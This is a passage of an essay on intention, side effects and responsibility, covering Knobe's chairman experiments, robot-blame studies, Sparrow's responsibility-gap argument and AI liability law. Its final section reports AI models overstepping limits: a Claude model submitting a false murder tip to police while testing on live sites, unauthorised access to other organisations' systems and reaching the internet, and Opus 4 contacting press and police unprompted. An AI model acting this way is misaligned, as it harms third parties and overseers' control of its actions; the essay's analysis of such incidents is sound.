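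People found it hard to explain why they distinguished harm used as a means from harm caused as a side effect. They gave an adequate reason 32% of the time, compared with 81% for those who had judged an action worse than an omission. Some said they couldn't justify their answers, and others denied that the two cases differed morally. Hauser and colleagues compare the principle to a rule of grammar, which speakers follow without being able to state it. A sceptic could reply that when people can't explain an intuition, it may depend on something they wouldn't defend.

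### The chairman and the environment

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a story about a company chairman. In the version half of them read, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new program will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The program goes ahead and harms the environment. The other half read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

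Of the participants who read about harm, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about help said he helped it intentionally. The chairman was equally indifferent to the environment in both stories.

In a second experiment, 42 people judged a lieutenant who sends a squad up a hill, caring only about capturing it. In one version the move puts the soldiers in the enemy's line of fire, and 77% said he put them there intentionally. In the other it takes them out of the line of fire, and only 30% said he did that intentionally. Across both experiments, participants gave an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame when the effect was bad, but only 1.4 for praise when it was good.

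The philosopher Gilbert Harman noticed the pattern in 1976. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with someone who turns a trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a track where it kills a workman. In another case, a bystander turns a trolley to save five people and also kills one workman. The death doesn't help the rescue in either case, so if we say that the first person intended it but the bystander only foresaw it, our disapproval of the first person has influenced our description.

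This is a problem for the doctrine of double effect. If people call a harm intended because they already think it wrong, then intended harms tending to seem wrong is no evidence for the doctrine. Perhaps we say that the terror bomber intends to kill civilians and the tactical bomber does not because we already think that only the terror bomber is a murderer.

### How defenders can answer

A defender of the doctrine can point out that "intended" has a narrower meaning there than in ordinary speech. The damage to the environment is a side effect because it is neither the chairman's goal nor his means of making money, and the death of the workman beside the wildflower is a side effect for the same reason. The doctrine can still condemn both acts, because saving a flower is far from a proportionate reason for killing someone.

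Some philosophers add that people don't believe the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and say he did only to avoid seeming to excuse him. If so, people should stop saying it once they can blame him in another way. Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood reported this result in 2021. Their participants tended to accept a statement that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally, but did so knowingly and deserved blame.

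Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler, in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, suspected that people had accepted the statement because of its second half. They asked 67 people to rank four statements, which covered every combination of intentional or not and blameworthy or not. About 52% put "intentional and blameworthy" first, and 21% put "not intentional but blameworthy" first. In a second study, of 250 people, ratings barely changed when participants had other ways to express blame. This is good evidence that many people mean it when they say the chairman acted intentionally.

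The effect extends to other words. According to *Moral judgment as information processing*, when the outcome is bad, people are more likely to say that the chairman "intended" it, "knew" about it and "decided" to bring it about. Researchers disagree about the cause. *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* attributes the answers about harm to emotion, while *Cold Side-Effect Effect* reports that emotion does not explain them.

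Lymer and Blomberg, in *Experimental philosophy, ethnomethodology, and intentional action*, object that Knobe interpreted his results using an abstract summary of the case that differs significantly from the story participants read. In the summary, the chairman simply foresees an effect, whereas in the story a colleague tells him about the harm and he brushes it aside. Participants may have treated that dismissal as part of what he did.

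The controlled pairs provide the best answer to the objection. Ned and Oscar throw the same switch, kill one man and save five. People who read only one story had no reason to think worse of Ned except that he needed the train to hit the man, so their disapproval must have depended on the man's role in the plan. More generally, Cushman and Young (2011) suggest that we also judge what people cause and intend when nothing moral is at stake, as when someone knocks over bowling pins. If we can tell a means from a side effect in such cases, the distinction doesn't have to come from disapproval.

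So the influence probably runs both ways. The doctrine can still be right, but jurors' disapproval will probably affect whether they think a company intended a harm. A formal test is less vulnerable to this. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the chairman does not intend the damage, because he would start the program even if the environment would be damaged whether or not he did. Disapproval could still influence how someone builds the model, such as whether they treat a collision and a death as one event or two.

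A car company that expects its fleet to kill some people and save many more is in a position similar to the chairman's. If people judge the company as they judged him, they will blame it heavily for the deaths and give it little credit for the lives saved, especially if they think it cares only about profit.

### Robots at the switch

In 2015, Bertram Malle and colleagues compared a person and a robot in a dilemma where one death was a side effect of saving a larger group. Across two online experiments with 316 participants, people expected the robot more strongly than the person to sacrifice one for the many, and blamed the robot more than the person for doing nothing. They generally thought a person was allowed to make the sacrifice, but blamed the person more for making it than for doing nothing. They blamed the robot about equally for either choice.

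Scheutz and Malle used a different story, in which a human or robot repairman sacrifices one person as a means of saving four others. Participants judged this more wrong and more blameworthy than inaction, whether the repairman was a human or a robot.

These results suggest that people hold robots to a more utilitarian standard when a death is a side effect, but still object when a robot uses someone as a means. That would fit the doctrine well. However, the two studies used different stories, and some other difference between the stories could explain the results. A better experiment would vary only whether the death is a means or a side effect, as Hauser and colleagues did with Ned and Oscar.

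Findings on whether people judge robots and humans differently have also been inconsistent. According to the review in *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021), participants in the 2015 study thought it less wrong for a machine than for a person to divert the train. In a 2016 study by Malle's group, participants judged the actions of a person, a humanoid robot, a mechanical robot and a disembodied AI to be equally wrong. They blamed the humanoid about as much as the person, but blamed the other machines more for failing to save the larger number. A later study of a missile strike also found no difference in judged wrongness between human and artificial decision-makers.

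These averages obscure a basic disagreement over whether to blame a machine at all. In several of Malle's experiments, only about 60–70% of participants were comfortable doing so.

Research on cars has produced conflicting results too. In two studies that Stuart and Kneer describe, people blamed an AI driver more than a human driver for the same kind of accident. Kneer and Stuart's *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* cites another study in which people blamed an automated car less than a human driver for hitting a pedestrian, although almost half still blamed the autopilot.

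### What people think a robot knows

Stuart and Kneer's own experiment resembles the chairman's case. They told 513 Americans about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertilizer to increase the harvest. The fertilizer also pollutes the groundwater, a side effect that doesn't help the potatoes grow. In different versions of the story, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot able to make its own decisions. The researchers also varied whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and whether it made many people ill because the weather was dry or harmed no one because of heavy rain.

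Participants judged the act about equally wrong whoever did it. Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution mattered much more, and participants were about as willing to say that the robot knew as that the employee did. They showed no preference for the more cautious descriptions available, such as that the robot "had information" about the pollution. On average, they denied that any version of Jarvis wanted to pollute the water. They therefore treated the robot's harm much as they treated a person's, as something it foresaw but did not want. The researchers did not ask whether Jarvis polluted the water intentionally, so the experiment does not show whether Knobe's effect extends to robots.

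Participants blamed the robot somewhat less than the employee or the subcontractor. Oddly, they blamed it less when people became ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once there are victims, people want to find a human who can answer for the harm.

That explanation is plausible, but the finding is fragile. The difference was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution, and not significant when it didn't. In Kneer and Stuart's other experiment, which used a similar story, the outcome had no significant effect on how much people blamed the robot. One of the studies of cars even suggests the opposite, since the extra blame for AI drivers grew with the amount of harm.

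The other experiment had 347 participants and involved a risk instead of a certainty. Jarvis, now always a robot, uses the fertilizer despite a 20% chance of polluting the groundwater. The simplest version of Jarvis has concepts such as potatoes and dollars, but not pollution or human health. A more advanced version has all of these concepts and can work out what people are thinking. The most advanced version also has something like emotions.

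People blamed the simplest robot less than the other two, and were less likely to say it knew it was endangering anyone's health. The emotions made no clear difference. Kneer and Stuart treat knowledge of the risk as a measure of recklessness, but the *Model Penal Code* also requires the risk to be substantial and unjustifiable, and they did not ask participants about that.

Kneer and Stuart also conclude that people shift blame from a company to its robot as the robot becomes more sophisticated. The evidence for this is weaker. Participants thought the company acted less wrongly when it used a more advanced robot, but the difference in how much they blamed it narrowly missed statistical significance. They may also have been judging the company's own conduct, since putting a robot with no concept of human health in charge of a dangerous fertilizer is a worse decision than using one that can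 recognize the danger.

If people shift blame this way, companies have a reason to exaggerate what their machines understand. Experimenters could test for this shift by varying how the company describes the robot while keeping the robot's performance the same.

### How language models judge the same cases

Researchers have also given these tests to language models. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared the answers of 100 people with those of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 on ten stories, each in eight versions. In one story, an architect named Noor renovates a park, which temporarily deprives residents of a place they love. The versions differ in whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether Noor causes it or fails to prevent it.

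People rated harm as a means as more strongly intended and slightly less permissible than harm as a side effect. Both models showed the same pattern. But for the human participants, it mattered more whether the harm was avoidable. They rated avoidable harm as more intended, even though Noor's plan is the same whether or not the city would have closed the park anyway. This may be another case of blame affecting judgments of intention.

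The models' agreement with people is less impressive than it looks. The version in which the harm is a means contains the words "As a means to", so a model could respond to the phrase without understanding the plan. A military plan would not come with such a label. When GPT-4 helped to write the stories, it could not reliably distinguish means from side effects, and the researchers had to supervise that step. Noor's case also raises the problem of closeness again, with much lower stakes. Even people might disagree about it, because the renovation requires closing the park but does not require anyone to be disappointed.

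GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 are several generations old, so these results are a poor guide to current models. Researchers have since studied model reasoning more broadly, in papers such as *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) and *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026). *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) recreates both of Knobe's experiments for language-model agents, using his stories and sample sizes. A model succeeds if it reproduces the gap between the harm and help cases.

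Reproducing the gap is a sensible goal for a program meant to simulate survey participants. It would be a strange goal for a program that advises an investigator, because the program would also reproduce the influence of disapproval on judgments of intention. A better test for that program would be whether it can identify the means in an unlabelled plan, and whether it gives the same answer when the outcome changes from bad to good.

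### Why surveys can't settle what is permissible

These experiments can help predict how people will react to a crash or a strike, whom they will blame, and whether they will trust the organisation involved. Such predictions matter even when the reactions are mistaken. If people blame a car company for every death and ignore the lives its cars save, they may reject cars that would make them safer.

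Although 56% of people accepted Ned's act, whether it was permissible does not depend on how many people accepted it. Philosophers who agree about what people think still disagree about what those opinions imply, and a larger survey would not show which of them is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three responses. John Mikhail, one of Hauser's co-authors, takes the contrast between the trolley cases as evidence that an unstated principle guides our judgments. Thomson came to think that people approve of turning the trolley because they haven't thought about it enough. Others doubt that double effect explains why turning the trolley would be permissible, but take no position on whether it is.

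Surveys can still weaken an argument that depends on intuition. If people object to pushing a man off a bridge partly because it involves touching him, their objection is weaker evidence that the act is wrong because it uses him. Their objection is also a poor guide to cars and missiles, which kill without anyone touching the victim. According to the encyclopedia, the bystander at the switch has no special duty to anyone on the tracks, whereas an autonomous vehicle may have different duties to its passengers, other drivers and pedestrians.

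The finding that people expect robots to sacrifice one person for the many does not show that robots should do so. A manufacturer might want to build robots that behave this way, since the public would blame the robots less. But the person on the side track loses just as much when a robot turns the switch as when a human does, and the survey participants were not at risk. If a language model gave the same answer as the participants, that would add little support, because such models learn from human writing, including writing about trolley problems.

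## Who is responsible when nobody intended the harm?

If the strike on the rocket store was justified and killed the four residents the commander expected it to kill, he did nothing wrong and so deserves no blame. But he is still answerable for their deaths, because he knew the strike would kill them and so can't tell their families it was an accident.

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) apply to war Thomson's distinction between infringing a right and violating it. An act infringes a right if it denies someone what they have a claim to, and violates the right only if the act was also wrong. The commander infringed the residents' right to life but did not violate it.

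A 1910 case, *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Company*, shows that someone can owe compensation for a justified act. A steamship had finished unloading at a dock when a violent storm made it unsafe to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore through, while the waves threw it against the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court thought the crew had acted prudently but still made the ship's owner pay for the damage, because the crew had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense.

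Someone who foresaw a harm may also owe an explanation. The families can reasonably ask why the commander accepted the deaths. Foresight also creates a duty to look for safer methods. A car company that has read a year of its own crash reports can predict next year's crashes much better than it could predict the first ones, so it has less excuse for changing nothing.

Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody foresaw the harm. If a reasonable person would have foreseen it, someone may have been negligent. But when a machine learns from experience, the people who built and used it may have been unable to predict what it would do.

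### Programmer, commander, machine

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this problem the responsibility gap. According to Simpson and Müller, he thought the gap arises when engineers design a system to adapt to its surroundings, because nobody can then fully predict what it will do. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow turned the idea into an argument against autonomous weapons.

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI system, that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned or misidentified them. It has a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, but no human ordered or wanted it. Sparrow asks whom we should try for the war crime. His argument goes like this:

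1. An army may use a type of weapon only if we can normally hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. It would be unfair to hold the programmers responsible. They may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and a system that learns can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares them to parents whose children have left home.
3. It would be unfair to hold the commanding officer responsible. An officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that a shell will go astray. But an autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, so the officer's orders influence its actions without determining them.
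4. We can't hold the machine responsible, because punishing it would require it to be able to suffer. If it could suffer as people do, we would have to care about its death as much as a soldier's, and there would be little point in sending it to war instead.
5. Armies should therefore not use such weapons.

Sparrow's main reason for the opening premise is respect. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing our enemies, he says, we treat them like vermin. Their relatives are also entitled to know who decided to kill them and why. He accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents in war, but objects to weapons that would make this normal.

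He also extends the problem to decision aids. A fighter pilot may rely on a display that interprets radar data and marks other aircraft as friendly or hostile. If the display is wrong and the pilot shoots down a friendly aircraft, it is unclear whether we can blame the pilot. Requiring a person to approve each attack therefore doesn't guarantee that someone can fairly be held responsible for it.

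The argument depends on machines being independent enough to relieve the officer of responsibility but not sophisticated enough to bear it themselves. Sparrow compares them to child soldiers, who make their own choices without fully understanding them. He concedes that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still more like artillery.

### Fault in handing over the decision

Simpson and Müller think the example of child soldiers counts against Sparrow. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, abducted children, and he is plainly responsible for the killings they committed because he gave them weapons they were not competent to use. Simpson and Müller contrast this with the murder of the toddler James Bulger by two ten-year-old boys in 1993. If the boys' parents could not have foreseen the murder, perhaps no one was fully responsible for it.

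This is a strong reply to Sparrow's claim about the commanding officer. The officer decides whether to use the machine, even without controlling what it then chooses. An officer who knows that a weapon sometimes attacks surrendering soldiers, and unreasonably sends it where soldiers are likely to be surrendering, is reckless. An officer who never asks how the weapon responds to people who surrender may be negligent. Investigators also found that human decisions had made the deaths in Tempe and Minab more likely.

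*Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* (Miller, 2025) argues that unpredictability creates no gap in moral responsibility, even if it creates one in law. If politicians and commanders knew that a weapon was unpredictable, or should have known, they are morally responsible for the unjust harm that results from deploying it. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility.

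Miller uses a drone strike to illustrate joint responsibility. A soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, analysts study the drone's video, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. They kill the man together, so they are all responsible for his death. This idea fits military decision aids well because no single person does all the work. But it doesn't determine how much blame each person deserves. If each had only a small part of the relevant information, it may also be unfair to say that any of them should have known.

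Eggert worries that explanations based on human fault may underestimate how far a machine's actions are its own. That independence doesn't excuse people who knew about it when they deployed the machine. Responsibility is harder to assign when deploying it was reasonable. Suppose an army tests a weapon thoroughly, finds that it makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do, and uses it only as intended. If it then kills a civilian, perhaps nobody was reckless or negligent.

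### Failures that nobody had to prevent

Simpson and Müller accept that there may be nobody to blame in such a case, but argue that this is no reason to ban the weapon. They start with the example of a bridge, whose designers have to decide how reliable it should be, given its value, the cost of making it stronger, and who would bear the risk of a collapse. Simpson and Müller call the required reliability the tolerance level.

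Engineers must build the bridge to that standard, officials must inspect it, and drivers must obey the weight limit. If it collapses in conditions it should have withstood, at least one of these people is responsible. But if a flood expected once in 300 years destroys it, there may be nobody to blame, because the money needed to make it strong enough to survive could have done more good elsewhere.

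For some products, a single failure can't show whether anyone was at fault. Suppose a malaria drug should cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. If Andy takes it and hallucinates, we need to know how many other patients did too. If the drug meets the standard, the company isn't to blame, but it may still owe Andy compensation because it sold a product that it knew could harm people.

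By the same reasoning, Simpson and Müller think it could be permissible to use a robot that attacked, say, one civilian for every 100 combatants. They require that the robot expose civilians to less risk than an all-human army would, and that the risk be as low as technology allows.

One objection is that this is unfair to the civilians, because they never agreed to the risk and the soldiers the robots replace get most of the benefit. Simpson and Müller answer with imaginary policies for a population of 20 million. Two of these policies come from the philosopher James Lenman.

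| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but makes a million people five times less safe than if we did nothing. Policy G makes everyone safer, though some people benefit more than others. Simpson and Müller think robots that meet their conditions are like G, with the robots' own side in the group that faces no risk. They agree that giving everyone a risk of 1 in 2 million, which would also mean 10 expected deaths, would be fairer, but robots can't spread the risk equally.

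Simpson and Müller's argument is persuasive if the comparison covers the whole war, because an army with robots might attack more often, as an army with faster targeting software can. A government with robots might also enter a war it would otherwise have avoided. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that this objection is serious and that their argument leaves it open.

### Does a gap matter?

Some philosophers think the problem is exaggerated. Peter Königs argued in 2022 that people who worry about responsibility gaps need to explain more clearly when these gaps occur and why they are bad. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no gap. On his view, holding someone responsible involves several flexible practices, such as asking for reasons and correcting behaviour, and we can adapt these to machines.

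The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests that a robot could have a mechanism that plays a role similar to guilt. Guilt leads people to correct their mistakes, and this mechanism would prompt the robot to revise its picture of a situation when others criticise it. That might prevent the same mistake from happening again, which is one purpose of punishment, but it wouldn't give the dead soldiers' families someone who owes them an explanation.

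Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could volunteer to take "blank check" responsibility for whatever a military robot does. This avoids Sparrow's complaint about unfairness, because the person would have agreed to it. A defence minister, for example, could promise to explain each wrongful killing, arrange compensation for it, and resign if there were too many. But the promise would not make the minister guilty of a war crime that the robot committed unpredictably.

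In 2015 Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin proposed that all users of self-driving cars share the cost of accidents through a tax or compulsory insurance. They think a user whose car kills someone is merely unlucky and shouldn't bear the whole cost. To use invented numbers, if a million users' cars kill 20 people a year and each family receives $5 million, each user would pay $100 a year. They would still keep some liability on manufacturers, who would have less reason to make their cars safer if users paid for everything, but not so much that manufacturers stop developing the cars.

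Eggert points out that people can owe compensation without being morally responsible, such as when they caused a harm or benefited from it. If so, responsibility gaps mainly affect punishment. But she also thinks putting wrongs right is valuable, and that it is better for those responsible to do it. This could conflict with reducing harm.

Suppose human drivers in a city would kill 100 people a year and driverless cars only 20. Courts could hold a driver responsible for 60 of the 100 deaths, but nobody would be morally responsible for any of the 20. Keeping human drivers so that someone can be held responsible would mean 80 more deaths a year. Eggert says that preferring more harm for this reason would seem "fetishistic", because the value of putting wrongs right comes from people's rights not to be harmed. She leaves open how much accountability should count when the difference in harm is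 smaller.

The conflict is less serious for cars than it is in war, because an insurer can pay victims' families even when nobody is at fault. Families of people killed by a foreign army often have no court where they can claim compensation, so a public trial may be their only hope of redress.

### Risky agents without intentions

Many legal rules depend on someone's state of mind. In the United States, for example, public officials who sue over a false and damaging statement must show that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. If a chatbot has no state of mind, a company could replace a human writer with a chatbot and become harder to sue.

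In 2024 the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed that the law treat AI systems as "risky agents without intentions". Courts would hold a program to an objective standard instead of trying to discover what it intended. They would either presume that it intended the reasonably foreseeable results of its actions or ask whether it acted with reasonable care. The people and companies that design, deploy and use the program would be responsible. Ayres and Balkin argue that using a machine in place of a person should not lower anyone's duty of care.

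Presuming that a program intends every foreseeable result avoids many of the difficulties of finding an intention inside a machine. But, like Ashton's category of oblique intent, it ignores the distinction between intended and foreseen harm. That may not matter much if the only question is who pays, but it would matter a great deal in an English murder trial, where, after *Woollin*, showing that a death was foreseeable is not enough to prove intent.

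A court can apply the standard of reasonable care without deciding whether the machine had a mind. The court asks which precautions were available and whether their benefits justified the burden of taking them. This is close to what proportionality and Walzer's requirement to minimise harm already demand.

### How the law assigns the burden now

A fatal crash in Florida shows how a court can divide responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer. According to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), George McGee was driving a Tesla in April 2019 with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

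In August 2025 a federal jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver, McGee, responsible for the rest. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, which implies total losses of about $130 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Florida reserves punitive damages for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, so in this part of the award the jury was judging how badly Tesla had behaved.

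Tesla appealed. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court multiplies only Tesla's share, the limit would be about $129 million. If it multiplies the total losses, the limit would be about $390 million and the punitive award could stand.

The two sides also disagree about who created the danger. In September 2026 the plaintiffs argued that the Tesla driver had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Manufacturers say the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). Plaintiffs' lawyers replied in a brief that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026,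 *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). On 9 November Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

McGee's recklessness doesn't by itself clear Tesla of responsibility. If a company can foresee that drivers will trust a system too much, it has to guard against their inattention.

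Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns more of this responsibility in advance. Each authorised self-driving car will have a company that answers to regulators for how the car drives. The person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, but must take over when the car properly signals them to. The government's safety principles must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a stricter comparison than the average driver. Under a 2018 law, the insurer compensates victims first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government planned to implement the 2024 Act fully only in the second half of 2027.

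The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without proof that they were careless. Victims normally have to prove the defect, their loss and the link between them, but a court can presume a defect or a link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive's preamble says that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. Sparrow thought such behaviour made it unfair to blame the programmers, but the company's liability under the directive does not depend on whether they were to blame.

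Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by careless use of AI.

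### A false tip to the police

A general-purpose agent can do many tasks, so its developer can't list in advance every harm it might cause. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's language models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a police site, it wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone nearby who matched the description. The police system marked the message as spam, and no homicide investigator received it.

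Nobody told the model to deceive the police. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic concluded from the test record that the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. If that is right, misleading the police was a side effect of completing the task, and the model would presumably have written the same message on a copy of the page that nobody would read.

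The *Model Penal Code* makes it an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime when you know you have none. A person who sent this message would probably have committed that offence. But it is doubtful that the model knew anything in the legal sense, and Anthropic's staff did not learn of the message until September. A rule that requires knowledge may therefore leave nobody to convict. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, a court would ask whether the company had taken reasonable care.

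The answer depends partly on what Anthropic could have foreseen. For the test, it instructed the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. Whoever wrote these instructions had evidently thought about harm to real websites, but did not rule out submitting forms.

Anthropic also knew that its models could contact the authorities without being asked. BGR's *Claude 4 AI will try to report you to authorities* (2025) describes tests in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, was given access to a computer's command line and told to take initiative. When its users seemed to be doing something seriously wrong, it sometimes emailed the press and the police. Anthropic warned that the model might do this based on incomplete or misleading information. However, Opus 4 was reacting to apparent wrongdoing, whereas Haiku was making up an example,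 so the earlier results are weak evidence that anyone foresaw the false tip.

In its report on Haiku, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said the model often recognised a set of extreme scenarios as tests. The company therefore did not trust the results to show how Haiku would behave in real situations of that kind. Although the scenarios involved things like blackmail, this doubt shows that Anthropic knew there were limits to what it could predict about the model.

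None of this shows that anyone at Anthropic expected a false murder tip. But a reasonable person could have foreseen something similar without special research. If a program invents example tasks on random live websites and can submit forms, some of its inventions will probably reach people who take them seriously. Anthropic could have blocked submissions or used copies of the pages. Negligence therefore seems the most plausible charge. Recklessness would require evidence that someone recognised this risk and unreasonably took it.

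Simpson and Müller's standard leads to a similar conclusion. Even one false police report per 100,000 tasks would be too many if blocking submissions could easily have reduced the rate to zero. No regulator had set a limit for such tests, and Anthropic had built the model, designed the test and run it. On Miller's account, the employees who planned the test and approved its access to live websites would share responsibility if they knew, or should have known, how unpredictable the model was.

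Soon after the tip, on 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing records of its cybersecurity tests. It suspended those tests the same day after finding signs that Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that by 9 September the company had searched about 481 million records, covering many other kinds of test, and had found no other incidents as serious as four it already knew about, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A search for incidents like these could easily have missed a politely worded form.

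Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. The police called the overall delay unacceptable. The nine days seem harder to excuse than the 72, because by then Anthropic knew what had happened and whom to tell. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that American officials now require AI companies to notify the people affected by such incidents and fix the problem.

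Anthropic has since taken some of the precautions it could have taken earlier. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the company shut down the testing process, added a check for future tests, and cut off Claude's internet access during internal testing until it can show that its monitoring works. Anthropic is also changing the model's training to make such behaviour less likely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

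Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The police replied that their own safeguards had limited the harm but did not make the incident less serious. Both can be right. If the spam filter had missed the message and detectives had questioned an innocent man because of it, Anthropic might have owed him compensation, but its conduct would have been no more careless.
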